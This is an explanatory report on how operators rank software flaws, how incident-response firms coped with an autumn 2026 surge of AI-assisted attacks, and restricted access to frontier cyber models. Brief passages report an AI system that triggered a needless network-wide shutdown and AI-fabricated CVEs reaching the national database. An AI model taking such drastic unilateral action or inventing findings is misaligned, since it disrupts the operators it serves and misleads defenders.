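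A reachability check determines whether an attacker can make a particular program run the flawed code. Raina (2026), in *How AI Is Changing Patching and What Devs Need to Know*, gives the example of lodash, a popular library of small functions for web programs. If a scanner reports a flaw in one function, developers first need to check whether their program uses it. If it doesn't, the update can usually wait. The check requires access to the program's code, so it suits companies that write their own software better than a hospital that buys all of its software. Developers also have to repeat the check when the program changes, and they can miss cases where another library calls the flawed code.

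### Coverage and efficiency

Two measures help compare these methods. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025) defines coverage as the share of exploited flaws that a method selects for repair, and efficiency as the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit.

In an invented example, an operator has 1,000 open flaws and attackers will use 20 of them. Fixing the 400 most severe flaws catches 16 of the 20, so coverage is 80% and efficiency 4%. Fixing the 60 flaws with the highest probability of attack catches 14, so coverage is 70% and efficiency 23%.

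Most operators should start with the list of 60 flaws. Choosing the list of 400 instead takes 340 more repairs and fixes two more flaws that attackers use, or one for every 170 repairs. If a repair costs $500, the extra work is worthwhile only if each of those two attacks would cost the operator more than $85,000. A bank may well face losses that large, and could then choose the longer list if it has enough staff. The longer list is also better when a few cumulative updates would fix all 400 flaws, because the extra repairs then cost almost nothing.

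The two lists in the example differ in length, so they don't show that likelihood is the better way to rank flaws. An operator with the staff for 400 repairs could also fix the 400 flaws most likely to be attacked, which might catch more than 16. A fair test would give each method the same number of repairs.

### How well the scores have predicted attacks

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) ran such a test in *Ties at the Top*. For each CVE published between 17 March and 31 December 2025, they reconstructed the scores it had 30 days after publication. From 38,368 flaws that CISA had not yet listed, they selected the top 5% by CVSS and the top 5% by EPSS, then counted how many of the selected flaws CISA added to its list in the following 180 days.

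CISA added 40 flaws in that time. The EPSS list included 16 of them and the CVSS list five, while a random 5% would have included about two. In the first quarter of 2026, however, the CVSS list included four of 11 flaws and the EPSS list three. With so few flaws, this reversal is weak evidence against EPSS. In both periods, more than half of the flaws CISA later added were on neither list.

One problem with CVSS is that many flaws have the same score. In the 2025 test, 3,743 flaws tied at 9.8 for the last 1,678 of 1,919 places, so a tie-breaking rule determined 87% of the list. Martinuz and Ceravolo put the earliest published flaws first. The luckiest possible choice among the tied flaws would have raised the CVSS result from five to nine, still well short of 16. An operator that works through its "critical" flaws in the order a scanner lists them is also using a tie-breaking rule, probably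 without having chosen it.

Koscinski and colleagues viewed EPSS less favourably. They found that fewer than 20% of the flaws in CISA's list had scored above 0.5 before CISA added them, and Hellsten and colleagues report from the same study that more than 22% had no EPSS score before exploitation. The missing scores are a serious weakness. The 0.5 threshold is a harsh test, though, because a flaw with a 10% chance of attack can rank above nearly all others. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) reports that a method Shimizu and Hashimoto tested on 28,377 flaws caught 49% of the exploited ones with a threshold of 0.088.

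Koscinski and colleagues also compared four scoring systems on 600 Microsoft flaws. Only five flaws ranked in the top 100 under all four systems. Some disagreement is reasonable because the systems measure different things, but an operator that switches from one to another will get a very different list of urgent work.

EPSS version 5, the current version, came out on 15 June 2026, too late for any of these tests. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633 on a measure of ranking quality, against 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A random ranking would score about 0.025, and a perfect ranking would score 1. The improvement is large, but Empirical Security helps to build the model and sells support for it.

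A scoring system that performs better on average doesn't help every operator equally. Hellsten and colleagues compared scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers disrupted in 2015. Flaws in substation equipment tend to get very low EPSS scores because criminals can't easily make money from exploiting them. A power company also has to worry about hostile governments, which have other motives, so it should give EPSS less weight than an online shop does.

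### Less detail in the national database

Most of these methods need facts about each flaw that a bare CVE entry may lack. For years, operators could get many of these facts from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NVD analysts aimed to "enrich" every CVE with details such as a severity score and a list of affected products.

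On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every CVE. Its staff had enriched nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still couldn't keep up (NIST, 2026). It now gives priority to CVEs that meet certain criteria, such as being on CISA's list (The Hacker News, 2026). NIST still publishes the others but labels them "lowest priority" and doesn't schedule them for immediate enrichment. It also moved the backlog of unenriched CVEs from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. NIST warns that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, and users can email to ask it to enrich a particular CVE.

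NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that issued the CVE number, often the software's maker, had already supplied one.

| Method | Main inputs | Effect of NIST's change |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | An assessor's answers about the flaw | Often no second opinion, and sometimes no score at all |
| EPSS | Description, CVSS answers, exploit code, attack records | Probably less accurate for new flaws with few details |
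| CISA's list | Evidence of attacks | None |
| SSVC | Evidence of attacks, answers about automation and control, the operator's own circumstances | Little direct effect, because CISA publishes its own answers |
| Reachability | Affected product, version and function | Operators must look for these in advisories or the code |

The missing product lists may cause more trouble than the missing scores, because many scanning tools use the lists to match flaws to machines. Without a list, a flaw may not appear in the operator's backlog unless someone reads the advisory.

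Other organisations already supplied most of the scores in use, which reduces the effect of losing NIST's. Martinuz and Ceravolo took about 60% of their flaws' CVSS scores from these organisations in both periods. Without those scores, CVSS caught one of the 40 flaws in 2025 instead of five, and none of the 11 in early 2026.

Teams that rely on outside vulnerability data risk prioritising flaws that don't exist. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm JFrog examined 55 CVEs from a single GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of the flaws. The fake entries still reached the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). One had a severity score of 10, so a team ranking flaws by severity would have put it at the top of the list. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that NIST has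 since asked the public how to modernise the database for AI-driven research.

### New deadlines for federal agencies

On 10 June 2026, CISA's compulsory directive *BOD 26-04* (2026) changed how quickly civilian federal agencies must patch. It sets deadlines according to four questions: whether the public can reach the machine, whether the flaw is on CISA's list, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether they would gain partial or total control. The questions come largely from SSVC, but one about exposure replaces SSVC's question about essential work and well-being. The directive does not use the severity score directly.

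The table rearranges the deadlines that InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04* copied from the directive. All are in calendar days.

| Public can reach the machine | Attack can be automated | Control gained | Not on CISA's list | On CISA's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |
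| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |

"Next upgrade" means the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, which could be years away. The directive therefore covers what to postpone as well as what to hurry. The deadline can also change. An agency may gain weeks by taking a machine off the internet, or lose weeks if CISA lists the flaw.

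According to Inside Privacy, CISA's guidance on checking for intruders gives staff two hours after a flaw is listed to work out which systems are affected. They should then save a machine's memory before patching, since a restart would erase it, and finish a report within 72 hours.

Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new deadlines. The law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls them "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and objects that the guidance does not cover flaws with no patch. The three-day deadline is much shorter than the 2025 median of 43 days for critical flaws, but few flaws are likely to meet the conditions for it.

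Agencies may also lack the answers they need. CISA's directive says that, for every CVE, CISA publishes answers to every question except exposure. But Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* found answers for only 45.8% of CVEs, so agencies would have to judge automation and control themselves for the rest. That figure may include many CVEs from before CISA's service began, and Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells its own answers.

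### Flaws that nobody has attacked yet

CISA's list and EPSS are both based on attacks that have already happened. If attackers can build an exploit within hours, the warning may come too late. The timing of CISA's listings partly supports this concern. Of the flaws published in Martinuz and Ceravolo's 2025 period, CISA had listed 70 within a week and 92 within 30 days, and it added 40 more over the next 180 days. More than half of the listings came in the first week. The test of EPSS at 30 days excludes the 92 flaws listed by then, although operators most needed predictions during that time.

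EPSS can also react slowly. Martinuz and Ceravolo follow one flaw, CVE-2025-68613, whose score rose from 0.035 a week after publication to 0.638 after 30 days. *FORGE* (2026) cites two studies that found serious flaws with low or missing EPSS scores at the time CISA listed them. EPSS relies heavily on published exploit code, so it will probably miss some attacks if criminals use AI to write exploits privately instead of waiting for published ones.

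A related objection is that attackers can combine several flaws in a chain. One minor flaw might reveal a password file, and another might let any logged-in user become an administrator. CVSS and the other methods score each flaw separately, so both could stay near the bottom of the list. Recorded Future expects operators to have to reassess some medium-severity flaws for this reason. Checking for chains by hand is impractical at scale, since 100 minor flaws form 4,950 possible pairs, but an AI agent can try many of them with little effort.

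Despite both objections, past attacks remain a useful guide because attackers still seem to rely mostly on familiar weaknesses. But operators also need a way to handle new flaws without waiting for evidence of an attack.

One answer is to patch exposed machines first. Teams can judge whether a machine is exposed, whether an attack can be automated and how much control it would give the attacker without any record of past attacks. For example, DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, reported on 27 October that agencies had until 29 October, eight days after the fix came out, to deal with the flaws. Under the new table, a public web server with these flaws would probably have had a three-day deadline even before CISA listed them, because attackers could automate the attack and run commands without a password.

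Patching exposed machines first can also stop an attack that chains flaws together, if attackers can reach the first flaw from the internet. It does less against an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and then uses flaws inside the network. The evidence for this approach is indirect. Flaws in public-facing services were already a common way into networks in 2025, but nobody yet knows whether CISA's deadlines will reduce break-ins.

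Teams can also install patches automatically by default and reserve human judgment for exceptions. Nobody then has to predict which flaws attackers will choose, and one update can fix several flaws that attackers would use together. Recorded Future, a security company, expects automated repair to become necessary but wants a person to approve any action on high-impact systems. Its advice is not based on a test. Chrome's automatic updates show that the approach can work for a browser, where a bad update does limited damage and the maker can quickly replace it. November's outages are a reason to be more careful with systems that an organisation can't do without.

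AI could also help assess the flaws. A model can read an advisory, answer the SSVC questions, trace whether a program uses the flawed function and look for combinations of minor flaws. There is less evidence that its answers are reliable. *FORGE* cites a study in which language models consistently overestimated the danger when answering SSVC questions and often disagreed with experts. Newer models may do better, but maintainers have also rated far fewer flaws as serious than Claude has. VulnCheck says its automated answers cover 90% of CVEs, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the answers are right.

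Exaggerated ratings are especially harmful when staff are short of time, because each flaw that a model wrongly rates as urgent delays the fix for one that is. Models are more promising for checking whether flawed code is reachable, since a developer can verify the result by following the path the model found through the code. When the model finds no path, the result is much harder to verify, so an operator that postpones a patch for that reason should still install it at the next routine update.

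## How many break-ins response teams can handle at once

When attackers exploit a flaw before the operator has patched it, an incident response team takes over. The team's response capacity is the number of serious incidents it can investigate and contain at the same time. A firm with 24 responders that needs six for each serious incident has a capacity of four. If each incident lasts three weeks, the firm can handle about 70 a year.

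Large firms handle far more. Unit 42, the response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysed more than 750 major incidents for its 2026 report, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Frontier AI Models and Cybersecurity Readiness*. If those happened over one year, Unit 42 took on about 14 a week. If each took three weeks, it would have had more than 40 open at any time.

The number of alerts from security tools is a poor guide to the work of responding to break-ins, because most alerts are harmless or take minutes to deal with. EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026) describes an 11-day campaign in October in which attackers used the AI program Artex against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The security company CrowdStrike confirmed follow-on activity at nine of them. All the targeted organisations had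 reason to check their systems, but far fewer needed a full response.

Patching capacity depends mostly on the operator's IT staff. Responders also need those staff to rebuild servers after a break-in, so a serious incident can lengthen the patch backlog.

### Which work needs specialists

Somebody first has to decide whether a warning is a real break-in, though software can do much of this sorting. The victim then holds a triage call with its insurer and possible response firms. Marsh, an insurance broker that coordinates such calls, helps clients get the insurer's approval and choose a firm that has the right expertise, has capacity for the case and meets the insurer's conditions.

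Containment means cutting the intruder off, for example by disconnecting machines and disabling stolen accounts. In 2025, criminals took an average of 29 minutes to spread from the first system they entered to others, and 27 seconds in the fastest case, according to CrowdStrike figures in MSSP Alert's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Put MSSPs and SOC Teams Under Pressure*. An outside team can rarely start work that quickly, so software or the victim's own staff have to take the first steps. Software can safely isolate a single laptop, since a false alarm disrupts little. A bigger shutdown needs a person who knows what it would interrupt and can question the evidence. Korn Ferry's *A New Threat for Cybersecurity Leaders?* describes an unnamed company that shut down its entire network based on its AI system's assessment and later found there had been no attack.

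The investigation needs the scarcest people, who work out how the intruder got in, which machines they reached, what data they took and whether they left another way back in. AI can search millions of log entries and put events in order, but an experienced investigator still has to notice what is missing, because intruders delete logs and some systems never kept any. If the team overlooks one hidden account, the intruder can return even after the victim rebuilds everything.

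Recovery depends more on the victim's own systems. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research group, links faster recovery to spare systems, separation between parts of the network, access to backups and effective incident response. Staff can automate much of the rebuilding if they have clean backups, but they need investigators to tell them which backups predate the break-in.

Lawyers and communications staff work alongside the technical team. The consultancy Oliver Wyman advises companies to choose legal, forensic and public relations firms in advance and confirm that the insurer accepts them. Legal deadlines can fall before the forensic work is finished. Japanese companies, for example, must report a breach of personal data within three to five days of discovering it, even if they are still looking for a responder.

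### When everyone calls in the same week

Suppose a response firm has 50 clients and four teams. Each client has a 2% chance of a serious incident in any week, and each incident occupies one team for a week. The firm gets one incident a week on average. If the incidents are unrelated, it will get more than four in a week about once in six years.

Suppose attackers exploit a flaw in software that many of the clients use, and break into 30% of them. The firm gets 15 calls in one week, takes four and leaves 11 waiting. The last three victims wait three weeks for a team. If the 15 incidents had been unrelated, they would have arrived over about 15 weeks, and the firm would almost certainly have started on each one immediately.

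Incidents with a common cause are called correlated. A larger firm copes better with unrelated incidents, because a busy week for some clients is usually a quiet one for others, but its size doesn't help with correlated ones. A firm with 500 clients and 40 teams would get 150 calls and leave 110 victims waiting, the same share as at the small firm. To serve all 15 of its victims at once, the small firm would need 15 teams, and 14 of them would be idle in an average week.

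Responders learn from the first cases what traces the attackers leave, and can then search for the same traces elsewhere. If this halved the time for every case after the first four, the last victims would wait two weeks instead of three. The benefit may be smaller if attackers use AI agents that vary their methods from one victim to the next.

A shared flaw also creates work at organisations that nobody has broken into. Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java component that a vast number of programs use to record their activity, became public in December 2021. The US Cyber Safety Review Board found that exploitation had been lower than many experts predicted, but one federal department reported spending 33,000 hours on its response, equal to about 16 people working for a year. CISA's 2026 directive adds to this work by requiring agencies to check for intruders when they patch some of the most dangerous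 flaws.

Companies can also become victims through a supplier. In 2023 criminals used a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations, many of which had never used the program themselves. On 13 November 2026 an attack on KARTE, a service run by the Japanese company Plaid, led to data breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026).

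An attack on one supplier needs fewer forensic investigators than 2,200 separate break-ins, because most of the evidence is on the supplier's machines. Each customer still has to find out whose data it lost and whom to tell, and some also have to make technical repairs. For example, after an attack on the cloud company Acquia, customers had to replace their security keys and reconnect the services they use to publish website changes (DysruptionHub, *Acquia tells customers to replace security keys after cyberattack*, 2026).

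### The load in October 2026

On 29 October the Israeli response firm Sygnia turned away an American company facing a ransom demand, a cryptocurrency company and several European companies. Its chief executive, Guy Segal, told Reuters that it rejected as many victims that day as in the first half of the year. Reuters surveyed 16 response, technology and insurance firms for Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Most reported large increases in October, many of them between 30% and 100%. The table lists some of these increases.

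| Firm | What it counted | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Calls from regular customers for response teams | Five times as many |
| Sygnia | Attacks | Three times October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than twice its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% on October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41% on October 2025, with severe ones level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% on October 2025 |
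| Sophos | Incidents | Level with October 2025, but billable hours up 23% |
| Huntress | Incidents | Level with October 2025 |

In the survey, many firms gave a range for the increase in breaches, with a doubling at the top, and two firms saw no increase in incidents. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, summarises these results as a doubling of breaches.

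Calls to response firms also rise faster than break-ins once firms start to fill up, because a victim that four firms reject before a fifth accepts it makes five calls. Counts of cases handled rise too slowly, because a firm with no free team can't take another case. The true increase in break-ins is probably somewhere between the increase in calls and the increase in cases handled.

Sophos's figures suggest that each incident took 23% more work than a year earlier, if all the extra hours went into incidents. Staff working the same hours would then finish about 19% fewer incidents, even if attacks did not increase.

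Rapid7's figures are the best reason to doubt that attackers using AI are overwhelming defenders. Its vice president Christiaan Beek, who was wary of that idea, said that lower-level intrusions were spiking while the number of severe incidents, which take up most of a team's capacity, stayed level. The level count could also mean that Rapid7 was already handling as many severe incidents as it could, but Beek did not say so.

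Other companies also report a shortage of responders. Executives at Mandiant (Google's response firm), CrowdStrike and Kroll told NBC News in early November that response firms had turned some victims away, though NBC did not say how many. Marsh said that incidents were increasing faster than firms could hire and train responders. EconoTimes, which reports both statements, cautions that they do not show that AI explains the wider workload. Marsh and the three response firms sell insurance or response services and benefit from a sense of urgency, but a firm has little commercial reason to admit that it turns customers away.

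No firm in the Reuters survey said how long victims had to wait or how much overtime its staff worked. The chief security strategist at NTT, a Japanese telecommunications company, said colleagues were complaining of exhaustion. Overtime helps only for a while. If the 24 responders in the example worked 20% longer, they would provide the hours of 4.8 teams instead of four, which is not enough to handle one more incident at a time.

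Criminals may have a similar shortage. When Segal's American caller tried to pay the ransom, the gang said it was too busy and asked the company to wait. This is one anecdote, but it fits the idea that AI agents speed up break-ins more than the work of making money from them.

### What Japan's figures count

Japan publishes more detailed figures than most countries on data breaches through unauthorised access. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) counts the reports companies filed about these breaches.

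| Month of report, 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was about five times September's and nine times the spring's. The half-year total of 2,094 reports had already passed the 1,256 for the whole previous fiscal year. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the commission's figures don't record how the attackers worked.

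The number of attacks may have risen much less than the number of reports. When a company hands personal data to a contractor, both may report the same breach. If all 2,200 companies in the KARTE case filed reports, that one attack would produce more reports than the commission received from April to mid-October. Suppliers also became more common targets in the autumn. Breaches at business cloud services rose from fewer than ten per month before the autumn to 52 in November, out of 237 breaches of all kinds, according to an MM Research Institute survey cited by Jiji Press.

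The count is also lower because it leaves out reports from finance and telecommunications companies, which go through other authorities, and from government bodies. The October figures are preliminary, and the number of people affected was still unknown for 197 of the 830 reports, nearly a quarter.

For response teams, the timing matters as much as the total. On 28 October alone, organisations including a life insurer, a discount chain, a video game publisher and a university hospital announced possible leaks, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). Even if many reports describe the same attacks, all those organisations need advice and legal help in the same few days.

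### Who gets help first

Many companies try to secure a place in the queue by signing a contract, called a retainer, with a response firm before any break-in. Kroll advertises "instant access to risk expertise" under its retainer. That promise is reasonable when incidents are unrelated. But if ten of the 15 victims in the example had retainers, the firm's four teams would take four of them. The other six would wait despite having paid, and the five without retainers would wait behind them. Retainers increase capacity only if the firm spends the fees on teams it doesn't need in a normal week.

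Insurance offers even less assurance of help. Insurers keep lists of approved response firms, called panels, but Marsh said that a place on a panel does not guarantee reserved capacity. Kroll is on more than 50 panels worldwide, so a shared flaw could send customers of 50 insurers to the same firm. A company that counts the firms on its own insurer's panel will overestimate the help it can expect.

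National teams can lend one another staff, which works well when an attack hits one country. In October, response firms in the United States, Israel, Europe and Japan were busy at the same time, so neighbours had little to lend. The EU's Cybersecurity Reserve, created by a 2025 law, pays private companies in advance to help in large incidents. It can move responders to where governments need them most, but it draws on the same limited group of specialists that companies call for help.

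CISA, the US national cybersecurity agency, entered this period weaker. Press reports in 2025 said it had lost about 1,000 people, close to a third of its workforce. It started 2026 without a confirmed director, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. Hendrix and Faler note that Lindsey Cerkovnik, a branch chief for vulnerability response in August, had left that post by mid-November. These facts don't show how many incident responders CISA lost or whether any victim waited longer as a result. CISA mainly helps public bodies and critical infrastructure, so an ordinary company would have needed a private firm anyway.

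AI could let the existing specialists handle more cases, and the gain depends on how much of their time goes into work that AI can do. Suppose log analysis takes 40% of the hours in an incident and AI halves it. Each incident then takes 20% less time, which gives the firm with four teams the equivalent of five. If AI did all the log analysis, the firm would have the equivalent of between six and seven teams, and at least eight of the 15 victims would still have to wait in the first week.

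These percentages are invented, and independent measurements from real break-ins are hard to find. Snehal Antani said in Axios's *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* (2026) that AI companies were encouraging customers to expect an "easy button" that does not exist. Antani runs Horizon3.ai, a security company that sells a competing approach. *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (Jones, 2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks also expects security teams to need structural changes to handle the workload. AI will probably help most in correlated incidents, where an investigator can identify the attackers' traces once and have software search for them at every other victim.

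When there are more break-ins than response firms can handle, the order in which they help victims currently depends mostly on contracts. EconoTimes reports that organisations without a retainer may get help only on a best-efforts basis. A hospital without a retainer can therefore wait behind a retailer with one, even though a delay at the hospital may do far more harm. A firm that changed this order during a crisis could breach its contracts, so it would have to write an exception for essential services into them beforehand. Governments could also pay firms to keep a team free for hospitals and water companies, but that team would be idle for much of the year.

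Firms can also split the work so that every victim gets some help early. In the example, if six responders each held two or three two-hour calls on the first day, they could advise all 15 victims on how to cut off the intruder. The calls would take 30 working hours, a small part of what one full investigation needs. The intruder would have less time to take more, but victims would still have to wait for a team to find out what the intruder had already taken.

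## Preparing before the flaws arrive

In the week a flaw becomes public, a response firm can't train new investigators and an operator can't replace its old servers. Preparation is work that is worth doing before anyone knows which flaw comes next. For example, requiring a second proof of identity at login limits what an intruder can do with a stolen password, however the intruder got it.

Early access to a capable AI model gives people a head start, letting them find and fix particular flaws before attackers with a similar model find them. This advantage shrinks as such models spread, but preparation keeps its value, and an organisation can prepare without anyone's permission.

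### Early access to the models

Project Glasswing started in April with roughly 50 organisations. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more from over 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new group included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors with few members in the first group. Many of them maintain software that other organisations run. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access.

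Partners used the model to search for the 10,000 serious flaws they reported, and many also used it to write patches and check new code before release. Anthropic reported in May that it helped staff at one bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Anthropic has not said how many break-ins the partners' work prevented, and it would be hard to know.

Security professionals outside Glasswing can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lifts some safeguards for work such as vulnerability research and authorised test attacks. In June Anthropic planned to extend the programme to Mythos-class abilities for specific defensive tasks.

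OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, is open to more people than Anthropic's Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity*. In August OpenAI introduced two levels of access, Blue and Red. The last row of the table shows how often OpenAI's models carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or building a chain of exploits, in a test from its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

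| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Any customer | Approved individuals and organisations | Approved organisations, with a few exceptions |
| What they get | General models with the usual blocks | Fewer refusals on some general models | Specialised security models and fewer refusals on the newest general ones |
| Advanced requests completed | 1.5% | 2.0% | 95.0% |

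The test shows that Blue users can't do much exploit work, but it gives little evidence about Blue's value for everyday work such as triage or studying malicious software. Blue also makes no difference on OpenAI's newest general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which keep their usual blocks for everyone without Red access.

Individual applicants for Blue must be adults with a paid plan. They must also verify their identity and register a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. Users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not share or resell their access. OpenAI warns that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees approval.

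OpenAI and Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet on 22 June to help open-source projects. Early participants included curl, Python and the Go programming language. Trail of Bits offers each selected project a week of an engineer's time, including patches. OpenAI says participants also receive a ChatGPT subscription and credits for using its models. The engineers check every security finding before a maintainer sees it, whereas Anthropic sent most of its reports without an independent check. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counts 64 proposed code changes and 51 reported issues across 19 projects in the first week.

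A single early fix can disrupt several planned exploits. OpenAI used GPT-5.5 to find a Firefox flaw, which Mozilla patched two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that awards prizes for demonstrating exploits. OpenAI says the patch led five of the six registered Firefox entrants to withdraw, and nobody demonstrated a Firefox exploit. Several entrants had probably built their attacks on the same flaw, which suggests that attackers could have found it too.

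### How long the lead lasted

GPT-5.5, a rival model, came close to Mythos Preview within weeks. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a small company network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference. Mythos Preview also completed a harder simulation that no model had solved before. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend.

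Attackers could not freely use either model. When Claude Fable 5 became generally available in June, it passed cybersecurity requests to an older model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The lead over ordinary attackers therefore lasted until somebody published the weights of a comparable model. In June, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the closed models, according to AISI, which had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model about level with Mythos 5, came out in November, which gave Glasswing's first partners a lead of about seven months and the June group about five. Their lead over the best-equipped attackers was probably shorter, because a hostile government may have its own models and criminals were buying illegally resold access to commercial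 ones.

### The argument over restricted access

Anthropic said it restricted access because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of a Mythos-class model. Without them, almost anyone could have exploited flawed software cheaply. Giving the model first to the maintainers of widely used software also protects many people with few participants, because one fix to Windows or Firefox helps everyone who installs the fix.

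Critics can point to how many organisations are left out. Anthropic itself expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, and two hundred partners are at most 0.1% of that number. Cost also excludes some organisations. At a July forum on AI-discovered flaws, Ken Williams of the technology company Broadcom said that organisations do not have equal access to the funds and computing infrastructure that the best security models require, according to the CVE Program (2026).

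This objection is weaker for organisations that buy all their software. They can't repair a flaw they find in Windows, so they gain more from Microsoft having the model than from having it themselves. The objection is stronger for a company that writes its own programs, or for an open-source project whose maintainers never got access to the model. Both can use the public models, which already find many flaws, but attackers may later find the ones those models miss.

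Restricted access also lets a few companies decide whose software gets attention first. OpenAI's criteria include an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which favours large and well-connected applicants. Anthropic consulted the US government before expanding Glasswing, which adds some public oversight, but governments can also withdraw access. Anthropic announced that the US government had used export controls to halt the use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Newer versions of both were available by November, but the order shows that a security team shouldn't depend entirely on one restricted model. Clear criteria and a right of appeal would partly address these problems without giving attackers access.

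A temporary lead can still do lasting good if repairs reach users in time, because a repaired flaw stays repaired after everyone has the model. At the start of November, maintainers had fixed only about 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them, so most of the head start went unused for that software. Anthropic had recognised the problem by June, when it said it would shift its support from finding flaws towards disclosing and fixing them.

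### What governments advise

In May, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's NCSC, told all organisations to prepare for a "vulnerability patch wave", a rush of software updates across everything they run. He expected AI to expose years of technical debt, old or insecure code that companies had put off fixing. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that he warned this could squeeze years of discoveries into a much shorter time.

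The NCSC advises operators to find their internet-facing systems first, then work inwards through cloud services to internal machines, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*. If they can't update everything, they should update the internet-facing systems first, then critical security systems. They should turn on automatic updates where suppliers offer them, and otherwise decide in advance how much disruption they will accept to update quickly. Large organisations should also check that their suppliers are ready. The NCSC's 2024 guidance already recommended updating by default, within five days for internet-facing software and a week for operating systems and applications, according to The Stack.

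CISA puts more weight on what to postpone, as the deadlines in its June directive show. To help agencies apply those deadlines, CISA (2026) also requires them to tag every machine the public can reach and confirm their list of internet addresses each quarter. Lindsey Cerkovnik, then still at CISA, told a conference in August that security leaders should think about how to convince their superiors that "not patching something, ever, is an option" (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

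Speakers at the CVE Program's July forum, which had more than 700 registrants, were similarly divided. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than fixing it would take. He added that about 80% of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no changes, although people still reviewed them. Robert Hansen of the firm Rude Evidence thought it unrealistic to give every flaw equal attention and wanted operators to set priorities using evidence of real attacks. The CVE Program did not adopt either position.

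Which advice is better depends on how hard the update is to install. On a laptop that updates itself, installing the patch takes less effort than deciding whether to. But when an update needs the manufacturer's approval or a factory shutdown, an hour spent on the decision can save days of work. The British and American positions also overlap, because the NCSC recommends SSVC, the decision tree behind CISA's deadlines, for systems that can't update automatically.

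On 22 June the heads of both agencies, their Australian, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts and a senior NSA official issued a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026). They advised organisations to patch faster and to take four steps that don't require a patch to exist: exposing fewer systems, dealing with unsupported systems, tightening control over who can log in and preparing for incidents. They acknowledged that none of this was new.

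### The dispute over "vulnpocalypse"

Officials and researchers also disagree about what to call the flood of flaws. Hendrix and Faler counted at least 25 names by mid-November, including "Bugmageddon", "Patchpocalypse" and "vulnerability tsunami". Security specialists had been using "vulnpocalypse" for months before Mythos Preview appeared.

Cerkovnik sympathised with people who dislike such names. She recalled a presenter at a CVE Program session saying, "Let's kill the word 'vulnpocalypse,' because it's just not accurate." In her view, an unserious name makes it harder to act on a serious threat, and people who hear a problem can't be solved may not try. Jerry Gamblin had made a similar argument at the July forum in a talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled". He said that alarming words lead managers and suppliers to respond badly, and that a growing list of flaws partly reflects more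 organisations finding and recording them.

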